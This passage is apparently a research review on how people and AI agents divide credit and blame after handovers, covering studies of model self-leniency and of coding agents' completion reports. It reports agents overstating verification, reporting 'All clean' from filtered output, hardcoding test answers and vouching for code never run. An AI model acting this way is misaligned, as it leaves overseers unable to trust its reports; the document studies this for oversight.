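In a handover, the agent often does most of the work and the person approves it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 people one of three versions of a fictional legal case. In each version, the outcome was inappropriate because somebody had given too little weight to mitigating information. The table gives participants' responsibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

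| What the AI did | What the human did | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis | Looked mainly for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.9 | 4.8 |

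In the last version, participants held the AI more responsible than the human who confirmed its recommendation. Onlookers might therefore be fairly lenient towards a supervisor who glances at an agent's summary and approves the change. But the versions differ in the AI's work and in the human's authority and chance to intervene, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. No version had a human assistant prepare the recommendation, so people might excuse a reviewer just as much if a colleague had done the analysis.

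Blame also depends on whether the person disagreed with the AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), mock jurors sided against a radiologist half the time when both the radiologist and an AI had missed a brain bleed. That share fell to a third when the jurors knew how often the AI misses such cases. The radiologist's defence was weaker if the AI had found the bleed. A supervisor who wrongly dismisses an agent's warning of a possible error may therefore be blamed more than if the agent had given no warning.

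### Which differences between the studies matter?

These studies conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. The bank experiments compared an AI partner with a human one, Dong and Bocian compared judgments of oneself with judgments of another person, and the driving and legal studies compared a more active AI with a less active one. The same supervisor could accept 56% of the blame with an AI partner but 45% with a human one, assign 64% to another supervisor in the same position, and accept less than 56% if the AI had done nearly everything.

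*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) reports another result that seems to conflict. Its 321 participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the human for shared decisions. But participants in the first bank experiment also gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, and still accepted more than participants with a human colleague did.

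The roles of the human and the AI probably explain some of the remaining differences. The bank scenario did not describe who made which decisions, so participants had to rely on their general beliefs about who is in charge when a person works with an AI. The legal case specified what the human could do. If the autonomy explanation is right, describing the bank's AI as highly independent should shrink the effect or even reverse it. The severity of the harm seems less important, at least within the range in Study 2.

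Uncertainty about who was at fault may also matter, but none of these studies varied it on its own. Participants knew that the Tesla's owner had chosen the assertive mode, whereas nobody knew what the bank employee had done. A payroll office could often find out who was at fault from the agent's log, so the bank results are most relevant to mistakes that people judge before anyone has read the log.

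### Blame afterwards and the duty to check beforehand

A supervisor who accepts most of the blame for an underpaid night shift may still have left the night-shift check to the agent. These experiments did not measure whether people who expect to take the blame also check more, which would help. Kupfer and colleagues' reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking.

Checking does seem to affect blame. *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a later study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it once beforehand. The extra reading lowered blame even though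 it found nothing, which gives people a reason to carry out visible checks whether or not they are useful.

Few studies measure both blame and duty. Liu and Li asked about both, but combined the answers into a single score. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) measured them separately. In two experiments with about 200 people each, participants read about bail cases and rated either the adviser or the decision-maker, who was sometimes a human and sometimes an AI. They blamed humans and AIs to a similar degree, but agreed more strongly that a human had the task of protecting defendants' rights or preventing new offences, and a duty to see that it was done. These differences were modest, the smallest being about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. People can therefore blame an AI as much as they would a human, even when they think the AI had less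 of a duty to prevent the outcome.

These participants were onlookers, so their answers do not show what duties people accept for themselves. They also rated the duties after learning whether the defendant had committed another crime, and rated them higher when the defendant had not. A defendant's later behaviour cannot change the duties someone had when deciding on bail, so knowing the outcome must have influenced their ratings. To find out which checks a supervisor thought were theirs, researchers would have to ask before anyone knew the night shift had been underpaid.

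## Do AI agents overrate their own share or judge their own work leniently?

The evidence that language models judge their own work leniently is stronger than the evidence that they overrate their share of joint work. GPT-5 was worse at telling its faulty code from its working code when it rated the code in the same conversation in which it wrote the code. In a game with shared wins and losses, pairs of agents together claimed slightly too much credit after a win, but not too much blame after a loss. When an agent's work for a person goes wrong, models mostly blame the agent, even when their instructions identify them as the agent.

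### Dividing credit in a foraging game

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* tested 800 agents, in 400 pairs, on a game that Deng, Garg and Mobbs (2026) designed for people. Players choose among nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. The reward is the square of the location's number, from 1 point at location 1 to 81 at location 9. Players lose 10 points if the predator attacks, which is more likely further along the line. They first play 120 rounds alone to learn how likely attacks are, then 60 rounds with a partner. Partners choose privately, and the game moves both to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, so choices of 3 and 6 put them at location 5. Each then sees the other's choice, and both receive the same reward or loss.

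After a win or a loss, players say how much of the credit or blame they deserve compared with their partner. They choose from five answers, ranging from 0 ("completely my partner") through 0.5 ("equally both of us") to 1 ("completely me").

*Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, a preprint of the study, describes the human participants, 764 people in two preregistered samples of 250 and 514. On average, people claimed a share of credit 0.081 higher (about eight percentage points) than the share of blame they accepted. For agents the difference was 0.031 (about three points). But the agents also differed less from one another, so relative to that variation their bias was nearly as large as people's (a standardised difference of 0.43 against 0.48).

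Deng says in Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* (2026) that the human result was surprising at first because people usually show this bias when it is unclear who did what. These players could see both choices, much as the sliding-puzzle players could see each other's moves.

Both differences are self-serving asymmetries, so they do not show whether a pair overclaimed.

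### Do the claims add up to more than 100%?

The study gives average claims separately for players who chose a safer location than their partner and players who chose a riskier one. It does not add up the partners' claims, but every round in which the partners chose differently has one player of each kind, so adding the two averages gives a rough version of the sum test.

| Players | Claim | Safer player | Riskier player | Total |
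|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Credit for a win | 43.4% | 65.6% | 109.0% |
| Agents | Blame for a loss | 43.0% | 56.8% | 99.8% |
| People | Credit for a win | 46.9% | 65.6% | 112.5% |
| People | Blame for a loss | 30.0% | 61.9% | 91.9% |

By this measure, agents overclaimed credit by about nine points, and their shares of blame added up to almost exactly 100%. People overclaimed credit slightly more than agents did and left about 8% of the blame unclaimed. The human total for blame is similar to the totals for pairs of human colleagues in the bank experiments.

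The totals are approximate because they do not pair each claim with the partner's claim from the same round. They also leave out rounds in which both players chose the same location. In those rounds, agents claimed exactly half of the credit and half of the blame on average, so their overclaiming across all rounds must be less than nine points.

Even the 109% does not prove that anyone was wrong, because there is no correct way to divide the credit for a win in this game, and each player may have a fair case for more than half. Suppose one player chooses location 4 and the other chooses 8, so both end up at 6 and earn 36 points. The bolder player can point out that they would have earned only 16 points at location 4. The more cautious player can reply that the predator would have been more likely to catch them at location 8. Deng suggests that people reason this way, with bold players thinking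 of the larger reward and cautious players of the danger they avoided.

Among people, the asymmetry came mainly from the safer player, who claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Among agents, it came mainly from the riskier player, which claimed 66% of the credit and 57% of the blame.

### Why the agents' answers are hard to interpret

All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a model Meta released in late 2024 that is far behind current models. Copies behave much alike, so the researchers gave each agent one of three short personas to vary their attitudes to risk. The boldest persona included the sentence "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." An agent with that instruction may also give bold choices more credit, which would raise the riskier player's claims even if the agent had no bias toward its own choices.

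The agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds and never claimed all of the credit or blame. A typical agent used only about two of the five possible answers, while a typical person used four. Any bias the agents had therefore shows up in only about a quarter of their answers. The scale may have been too coarse to detect more, since an agent that put its share at 55% would have had to round it to 50% or 75%. Each prompt also included a table of all earlier rounds with the agent's own answers, so an agent could have just repeated them.

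The agents' answers were also weak predictors of how they would behave. People with a larger bias gave less weight to their partner's preferences when choosing a location (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents (−0.15) and almost disappeared after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on agents' reports about themselves for oversight. For example, an agent that claims to have done half of the checking might behave no differently from one that claims three quarters.

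These agents were partnered only with other agents. Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite to users, so an agent might well claim less credit and accept more blame when its partner is a person. The next study found a similar pattern for blame.

### Who is at fault when the request was ambiguous?

The actor-observer asymmetry is easier to test in language models than in people, because researchers can ask the same model to judge the same failure from both positions. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 200 short accounts of work that went wrong for debatable reasons. In half of them, an agent works for a person, and in the other half, one agent plans work that another carries out. In one account, an agent is asked to "clean up the code" and deletes 12 lines of unused code. The request was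 vague, but the agent could have asked what it meant.

Each model judged every account twice. The account stayed the same, but the model was told once that it had done the work itself and once that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one, such as a vague request.

The next table covers the 100 failures between a person and an agent. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model blamed the agent, and they combine categories that Li and colleagues list separately. The third shows how often the model followed the actor-observer pattern, blaming something external as actor but the agent as auditor. The last shows how often it did the reverse.

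| Model | Blamed the agent, as actor | Blamed the agent, as auditor | Actor-observer pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 17 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 22 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 29 | 4 |

Across the six models, swapping perspectives triggered the asymmetry in 23% to 31% of failures between two agents. When the other party was a person, only GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B exceeded 20%. The abstract's figure of "over 20% of cases for most models" is therefore true only of failures between agents.

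A model can also change its answer by chance, but that should happen about equally often in each direction. For most of these models, the actor-observer pattern was several times as common as the reverse, so the effect looks real. GPT-5.1 showed the pattern in five cases and the reverse in one, which is too few to be sure.

Even as actors, all six models blamed the agent in most of the cases involving a person. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 of the 100 cases and never blamed something external from both, which is the opposite of deflecting fault. But when the failure was between two agents, GPT-5.1 as actor blamed itself in only 45 cases.

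That difference would fit the idea that models avoid blaming users, and Li and colleagues describe the untrained models as tending to side with the user. But the accounts may not have been as balanced as the researchers intended. For the cases involving a person, they asked for an assistant that follows the literal request, confidently delivers something unhelpful and never voices a doubt. A fair-minded reader might often blame that assistant. In addition, GPT-5.1 was judging accounts it had written.

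In the cases involving a person, the actor's instructions described the model as a helpful assistant, while the auditor's described it as a quality reviewer. Reviewers look for faults, so some of the change between the two viewpoints may come from the assigned role and not from whether the model was judging its own work.

An agent that accepts blame too readily could cause problems in the payroll office. Suppose the brief omits the rule for rounding overtime hours, and the agent chooses one that conflicts with the staff contract. If the agent takes all the blame when someone complains, the supervisor may not notice the omission and may repeat it in the next brief.

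### Training a model to give the same answer from both sides

The ambiguous cases cannot show which of a model's two answers was wrong, because nobody can say who was at fault in them. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test from tasks where the cause of failure is known. A model had to answer a financial question or write a database query using material retrieved in an earlier step. The cause of a failure was external if the material lacked something essential, and internal if the material was sufficient but the answer was still wrong.

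They then trained Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the six models, to reason in three steps. It first writes the reaction its role suggests, such as an actor's complaint about missing information, then checks that reaction against the evidence and reaches a conclusion. Training began with examples written by GPT-5.1 and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for following the format, identifying the right cause and answering the task correctly.

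On the financial questions, the model went from diagnosing 50% of cases correctly to 71%, and the actor-observer pattern fell from 23% of cases to 5%. On the database queries, accuracy rose from 35% to 61% and the pattern fell from 22% to 10%. Telling the untrained model to follow the three steps produced between a third and just over half of these improvements, depending on the measure.

The trained model still misdiagnosed 29% of the financial cases and 39% of the database cases. A model can give the same answer as actor and as auditor and be wrong both times, so an office that checks only whether the two answers agree could miss many errors.

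### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Li and colleagues' models were responding to a known failure. When an agent hands back a finished program, any mistakes are usually still unknown, so a more useful question is whether the agent can detect them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* using SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the tests to see whether it worked.

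They collected ratings in three ways. For the baseline, they put the patch in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "same turn" version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the "previous turn" version, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

They used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A model that always rates working patches higher scores 1, and one that rates at random scores 0.5.

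| How GPT-5 saw its patch | AUROC | Approximate share of pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| As its own previous reply | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches, where leniency can do the most harm, more than its ratings of working ones. If it had added two points to every rating, the order of the ratings would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

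Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC did not drop in this way when it rated GPT-5's patches, staying at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. Across the models, ratings were generally most inflated when the model had written the patch itself. Khullar and colleagues point out that this makes the problem easy to miss. A developer who tests a model on other models' code may find that it reviews almost perfectly, then rely on it to review its own.

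When a supervisor receives a program and types "Are you sure this is correct?", the situation is close to the "previous turn" version. Copying the program into a new conversation and asking there takes little effort and should produce a more critical answer. But the same model still has the blind spots that led to a mistake, so this does not replace an independent check.

The experiment was simpler than most work with agents because the models wrote each patch in a single step. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions in which an agent tests and revises its work, where a failed test can give the agent better evidence than its own impression of the code. An AUROC of 0.99 is also very high for judging code by reading it, and both the baseline and the size of the drop could differ for other kinds of software.

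### Does a model have to know that the work is its own?

Telling a model that it wrote something seems to affect its ratings less than where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested this with patches that contained security flaws. In new conversations, they told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The average risk ratings for these versions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Models rated the risk considerably lower when the patch appeared as their own earlier reply.

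Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to have found the opposite with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no text, so none could recognise its own style.

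When the sets had no labels, seven of the ten models rated their own sets higher on average. Differences in the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges explained most of this. Kimi K2.6, for example, favoured its own sets by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for both factors and left out two models that gave almost everything similar scores, models favoured their own sets by an average of 0.003 points.

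Sets labelled as "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average, and sets labelled as coming from "another language model" scored about 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the first label tended to raise scores and the second to lower them.

The conflict with Khullar and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%, so they could have missed an effect of nearly the same size when comparing patches with different labels. The tasks also differ. Story elements have no right answer, so a label can influence the score more than it can when the model is assessing a security flaw.

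Khullar and colleagues suspect that a model somehow recognises its own patch, since the effect was weaker for patches by other models. If so, the model probably cannot report recognising it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and other commercial models could tell which of two programs they had written. Most tended to pick the longer one, so models that write long programs appeared to recognise their own work, while models that write short ones did worse than chance. Across 14 pairings, a model's success correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer. It remains unknown why a model is lenient towards its own patch.

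### How models divide credit between other people

A model and its partner may also disagree about their shares because they use different rules for dividing credit. Researchers can study a model's rule without any bias towards itself by asking it to judge two other people. In Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues' *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), three OpenAI models read about pairs of contestants who tried to lift a box together. Each contestant applied a force equal to their strength multiplied by their effort, which was the fraction of their strength they used. The pair succeeded if their combined force was at least the weight of the box. The models rated each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

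Suppose one contestant has a strength of 10 but uses only 30% of it, while the other has a strength of 3 and uses all of it. Each applies a force of 3, so together they can't lift a box that weighs 7. People tend to blame the stronger contestant, who could have lifted the box alone. The models' blame ratings for the two were about equal, because the ratings depended mainly on how much force each had applied.

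A formula based only on force fitted GPT-4's answers fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. The formula that best fitted people's answers, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90, combined each contestant's effort with whether more or less effort could have changed the outcome. GPT-4 agreed closely with people about who deserved credit, but much less about who deserved blame.

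*Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten models from three companies. Force best accounted for seven of them overall, and larger models tended to agree more with people about failures. One of the seven was Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in the foraging game. In that game, agents and people also differed mainly after failures. For each location they went beyond their partner, agents claimed 4.9 points more of the credit after a win and 3.6 points more of the blame after a loss. People claimed 4.2 points more of the credit and 6.6 points more of the blame.

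If the agent judges by output and the supervisor by effort, their claims could total more than 100% without any egocentric bias. Suppose the payroll agent runs 300 automatic tests while the supervisor spends a difficult hour comparing two pages with the staff contract. The agent might claim 90% of the checking and the supervisor 50%, for a total of 140%, even though each would give the same figures if they were judging two strangers. To detect this, researchers could ask both parties to divide the credit in somebody else's handover as well as their own.

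The models in these box-lifting studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may weigh effort differently. The researchers suggest that telling a model the contestants will work together again might lead it to give effort more weight, but they have not tested this.

### Contribution, fault and quality

None of these studies asked an agent how much of the checking it had done, and they measure different things.

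| Study | What the models judged | What it measures | Is there a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* | Their own share of a win or loss | Contribution, mixed with fault after a loss | No |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the agent or something external caused a failure | Fault | Only in the retrieval tasks |
| Khullar and colleagues | Whether a patch is correct | Quality | Yes, from running the tests |
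| Chae and colleagues | How good a set of story elements is | Quality | No |
| Xiang and colleagues; Bigelow and colleagues | Two other people's credit or blame | Contribution and fault | No |

None of these studies covers the checking an agent is responsible for. The closest case is the request to clean up the code. A model might blame the agent because it should have asked what the request meant, or because it misread a clear request. The model can only choose between "internal" and "external", so its answer doesn't show which reason it had.

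Leniency about quality could still lead an agent to check less. An agent that rates its faulty program as probably correct has less reason to run another test, and may describe the program too favourably in its completion report. Khullar and colleagues measured only ratings and decisions to approve code, so whether lenient models also test less is an open question.

A supervisor also cannot predict how critical a model will be of its own work from how it assigns blame. In one of these studies, GPT-5 blamed the agent in 73 of 100 failures when its instructions said that it was the agent. In another, it overrated its own faulty patches when it did not know that they had failed. The tasks were different, but an agent could be too confident before release and too apologetic afterwards.

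Nobody seems to have repeated the foraging game, the actor-auditor comparison or the patch ratings with the models released in autumn 2026. GPT-5.1 showed less of the actor-observer pattern than GPT-5 when the other party was a person, but the same amount (23%) when the other party was another agent. It would therefore be unwise to assume that newer models no longer have these biases, or that they have them to the same degree.

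## After a handover, has the output been checked as well as each side believes?

The output has often not been checked as well as each side believes. Coding agents usually test their work, but some then claim more than the tests showed, and a few vouch for a final version of the code that they never ran. People who review an agent's work usually check some of it too, but they are often confident about code or answers that still contain an error. In only some of these failures does anyone overstate how much they checked.

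### False claims that agents admitted

The finding that 37% of coding agents' reports contained an unfaithful claim came from a random sample. Yang and colleagues also built a separate collection to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They started with 1,221 passages in which other researchers had noticed an agent describing its own work inaccurately. They kept the cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. The records were good enough to classify 339 claims from 258 cases.

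| What the agent got wrong | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what its work achieved | 235 | 69% |
| Misreported a quantity, an action or the result of a check | 45 | 13% |
| Gave an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | 12% |
| Credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8% |

The rows add up to more than 339 because some claims belong in more than one of them.

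None of these categories counts claims about testing. The closest match is a group of 21 claims (6%) within the second row, in which the agent misreported the result of a check or lookup. In one case, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but filtered the output so that it saw only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The filtered output didn't show whether the tool had found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

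In another 56 claims (17%), included in the first row, an agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something larger worked. One agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested whether it would start, using a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

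An agent can also run a real check on the wrong version. After uploading a fix, one agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the version before the fix. A payroll agent could make the same mistake by testing last month's program and reporting on this month's. Even if it listed its checks accurately, its supervisor would be wrong about which program it had tested.

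### Why this collection cannot give a base rate

The collection contains only claims that a user disputed and the agent then admitted were wrong. It therefore has no accurate claims for comparison, and it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. It can show what admitted false claims look like, but not what share of all claims are false.

The collection may also overrepresent false claims that users can easily notice. Users notice when a program still crashes, but if it seems to work, they have less reason to notice that an agent misdescribed a test. Suppose agents make 50 false claims about tests and 50 about whether a program works, and users catch five of the first kind and 40 of the second. The collection would then contain eight times as many of the second kind. The 6% could therefore understate how often agents misreport their checks.

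The random sample avoids this problem because Yang and colleagues chose the reports without knowing whether anyone had complained. They drew 500 sessions, took one report from each where they could, and excluded unsuitable reports, which left 435. Of these, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

Even so, the researchers caution that the 37% describes their sample, not coding agents in general. The programmers worked on public projects and had agreed to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical. The researchers also took only one report per session, so a long session with many reports counts no more than a short one.

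### Can another model find the false claims?

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log of the work that came before it. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims it found | Alarms that were correct |
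|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Simple request | 60% | 79% |

These figures imply that about 480 of the claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them, and the simple request missed about 195. A supervisor who pastes a report and its log into a second model and asks whether anything looks false can expect it to miss many unfaithful claims.

The researchers decided the right answers themselves, and they acknowledge that their judgments may share errors with FaithDetector. Some cases also depend on how much proof a claim needs. In one report, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

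A detector of this kind can find claims in a report that go beyond the log, but it can't find a check that is missing from both. If the payroll agent never tested the night shift and never said that it had, its report would be faithful to the log and the detector would not flag the missing test.

### Reports of success and reports of failure

An audit that compares every final report with the records doesn't depend on users' complaints. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents that had to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They checked each report against the coding agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received, and counted the report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it.

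| | Building a new agent | Improving a working agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted nine of the 61 reports (15%), and all nine were among the 40 that claimed completion (23%). If the contradicted reports had been spread at random, this would have happened less than 2% of the time. An admission of failure therefore seems to be a good sign that the rest of a report is accurate, partly because an agent that says it didn't finish has made fewer claims that a log could contradict. The sample is also small, so even if the records contradicted one in ten reports that admitted failure, a sample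 of 21 would contain no contradicted reports about 11% of the time.

Four of the six unsupported reports about new agents clearly overstate how much was checked. In each, the coding agent said that its code worked or that it had verified it, but it never ran the final version of the code, or of the part in question. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases it was given, but it had tested only earlier versions, all of which differed from the file it delivered.

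The other two contradicted results that the coding agent had already seen. Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the feedback on both example cases had shown no matching citations.

Some of the finished products also misreported their own work. In a third group of tasks, the coding agents added features to existing AI agents. In 13 of the 33 attempts that delivered something, the modified agent reported at least one outcome that its own records contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, when the records showed it had never applied it. A person who uses such an agent receives unreliable reports from it after the original handover.

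### When an accurate report describes poor work

The records did not contradict most claims of completion, but the work could still be poor. Wang and colleagues tested each new agent on six hidden cases and scored it from 0 to 100. Only three of the 50 agents scored above 50, so at least 20 of the 23 reports that claimed completion described an agent that scored 50 or less.

The researchers did not count a poor score against a report, because the coding agent could still have described its own tests accurately. Many of the products worked on the two example cases and failed on others. In 11 attempts, the new agent ended development with a score of at least 90 on the examples, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had its answers to the two examples written into the program.

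Asking for more testing did not clearly solve this. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues told a coding agent to invent more test cases and run its product on them. The average score rose from 39 to 49 on one task, which was within the normal variation between attempts, and from 30 to 31 on another. With only three attempts per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The main comparison also used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may build better products or report on them more accurately.

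### Agents that always ran the tests

There is good evidence that agents do not routinely claim to have run tests they never ran. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of written rules changed how four coding agents behaved on tasks in 20 small software projects. The main analysis covers 504 steps, each ending with a message to the user. Dhuri's software could read the commands of two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and these two had run the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps.

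Dhuri also looked for signs that agents had weakened the tests to make them pass, and found no case in which an agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed.

The 288 steps show that these agents test small projects when the task asks for tests, but not how much agents test when nobody asks. An agent that runs the tests before its final message could also edit the code after testing it, which could produce the problem in *AgentSWE*, where the delivered code differed from the code that had run.

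Dhuri wrote a set of hidden tests for each project. In 209 of the 504 steps, the agents claimed to have completed the task, and in 11 of those (5%), fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri calls these over-claims, but the agents' statements about their own tests were true. Two more over-claims came from a separate set of tasks, for a total of 13.

All 11 steps came from Codex CLI when it had the page of rules. One rule required any request a user might send twice, such as a payment, to carry a key that prevents the program from acting on it twice. Codex CLI applied this to requests that the task had not mentioned. Its own tests passed, but most of the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. The rule conflicted with another that required Codex CLI to do exactly what the task asked. The 11 steps also came from only four projects, each with three steps, and the later steps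 inherited the first mistake. The 5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

A payroll agent could misread an overtime rule, write tests based on its misreading, and truthfully report that they all passed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. Someone still has to check that the tests reflect what the user wanted.

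### Confident programmers who missed the error

People's confidence in work they have reviewed is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the checks that came with the task. Participants had to run those checks, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

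In one task, the program had to total each customer's approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this bug. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28 and left 43 in the code. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed more of the defects, 51% compared with 28%, but did not become noticeably less confident about the ones they missed.

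The researchers traced what participants had done in each case where the defect remained.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked into a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

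In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant had done more checking than the task required and could truthfully have said "I checked it." But most of these checks were too general to reveal the defect, so the participants saw only evidence that the code worked.

People were rating the code rather than their own checking, so high confidence does not by itself show that they overstate how much they checked. Someone can know that they ran only one test and still feel sure that the code is right.

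### Do people know how thoroughly they checked?

*Looks Fine to Me* also asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and compared the ratings with logs of what they did. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they tended to have spent longer on the task (a correlation of 0.26) and to have run the code by hand more often (0.16). Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings.

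The ratings were somewhat related to results. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and left the other in the code rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. They may have remembered checking more carefully, or felt thorough because they had found something.

Ratings from different people were not comparable. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings had not spent significantly longer or run the code significantly more often than those who gave themselves low ones. If one payroll supervisor calls their review very thorough and another calls theirs fairly thorough, the first did not necessarily do more.

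None of this shows whether people overrate their checking on average, because no number of minutes or test runs corresponds to a rating of 4 out of 5.

### Skill, effort and trust

Several simpler causes, including inexperience, could explain why people missed the defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it makes sense that people who understand more of the code find more of its faults.

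Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that a longer review would have helped the others. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. This person had a lower standard for how much checking was needed, which is different from misremembering how much they did.

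Others left some of the checking to the agent. One participant mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle unusual cases. This participant expected the agent to check its own work, which is risky because models tend to judge their own code leniently within the same conversation.

After a failure, a single good result from the agent may also be enough to restore people's trust and make them less careful. Some tasks had an obvious defect, which made the supplied checks fail. When the next task had a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this as suggestive.

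### A better display that made people more confident

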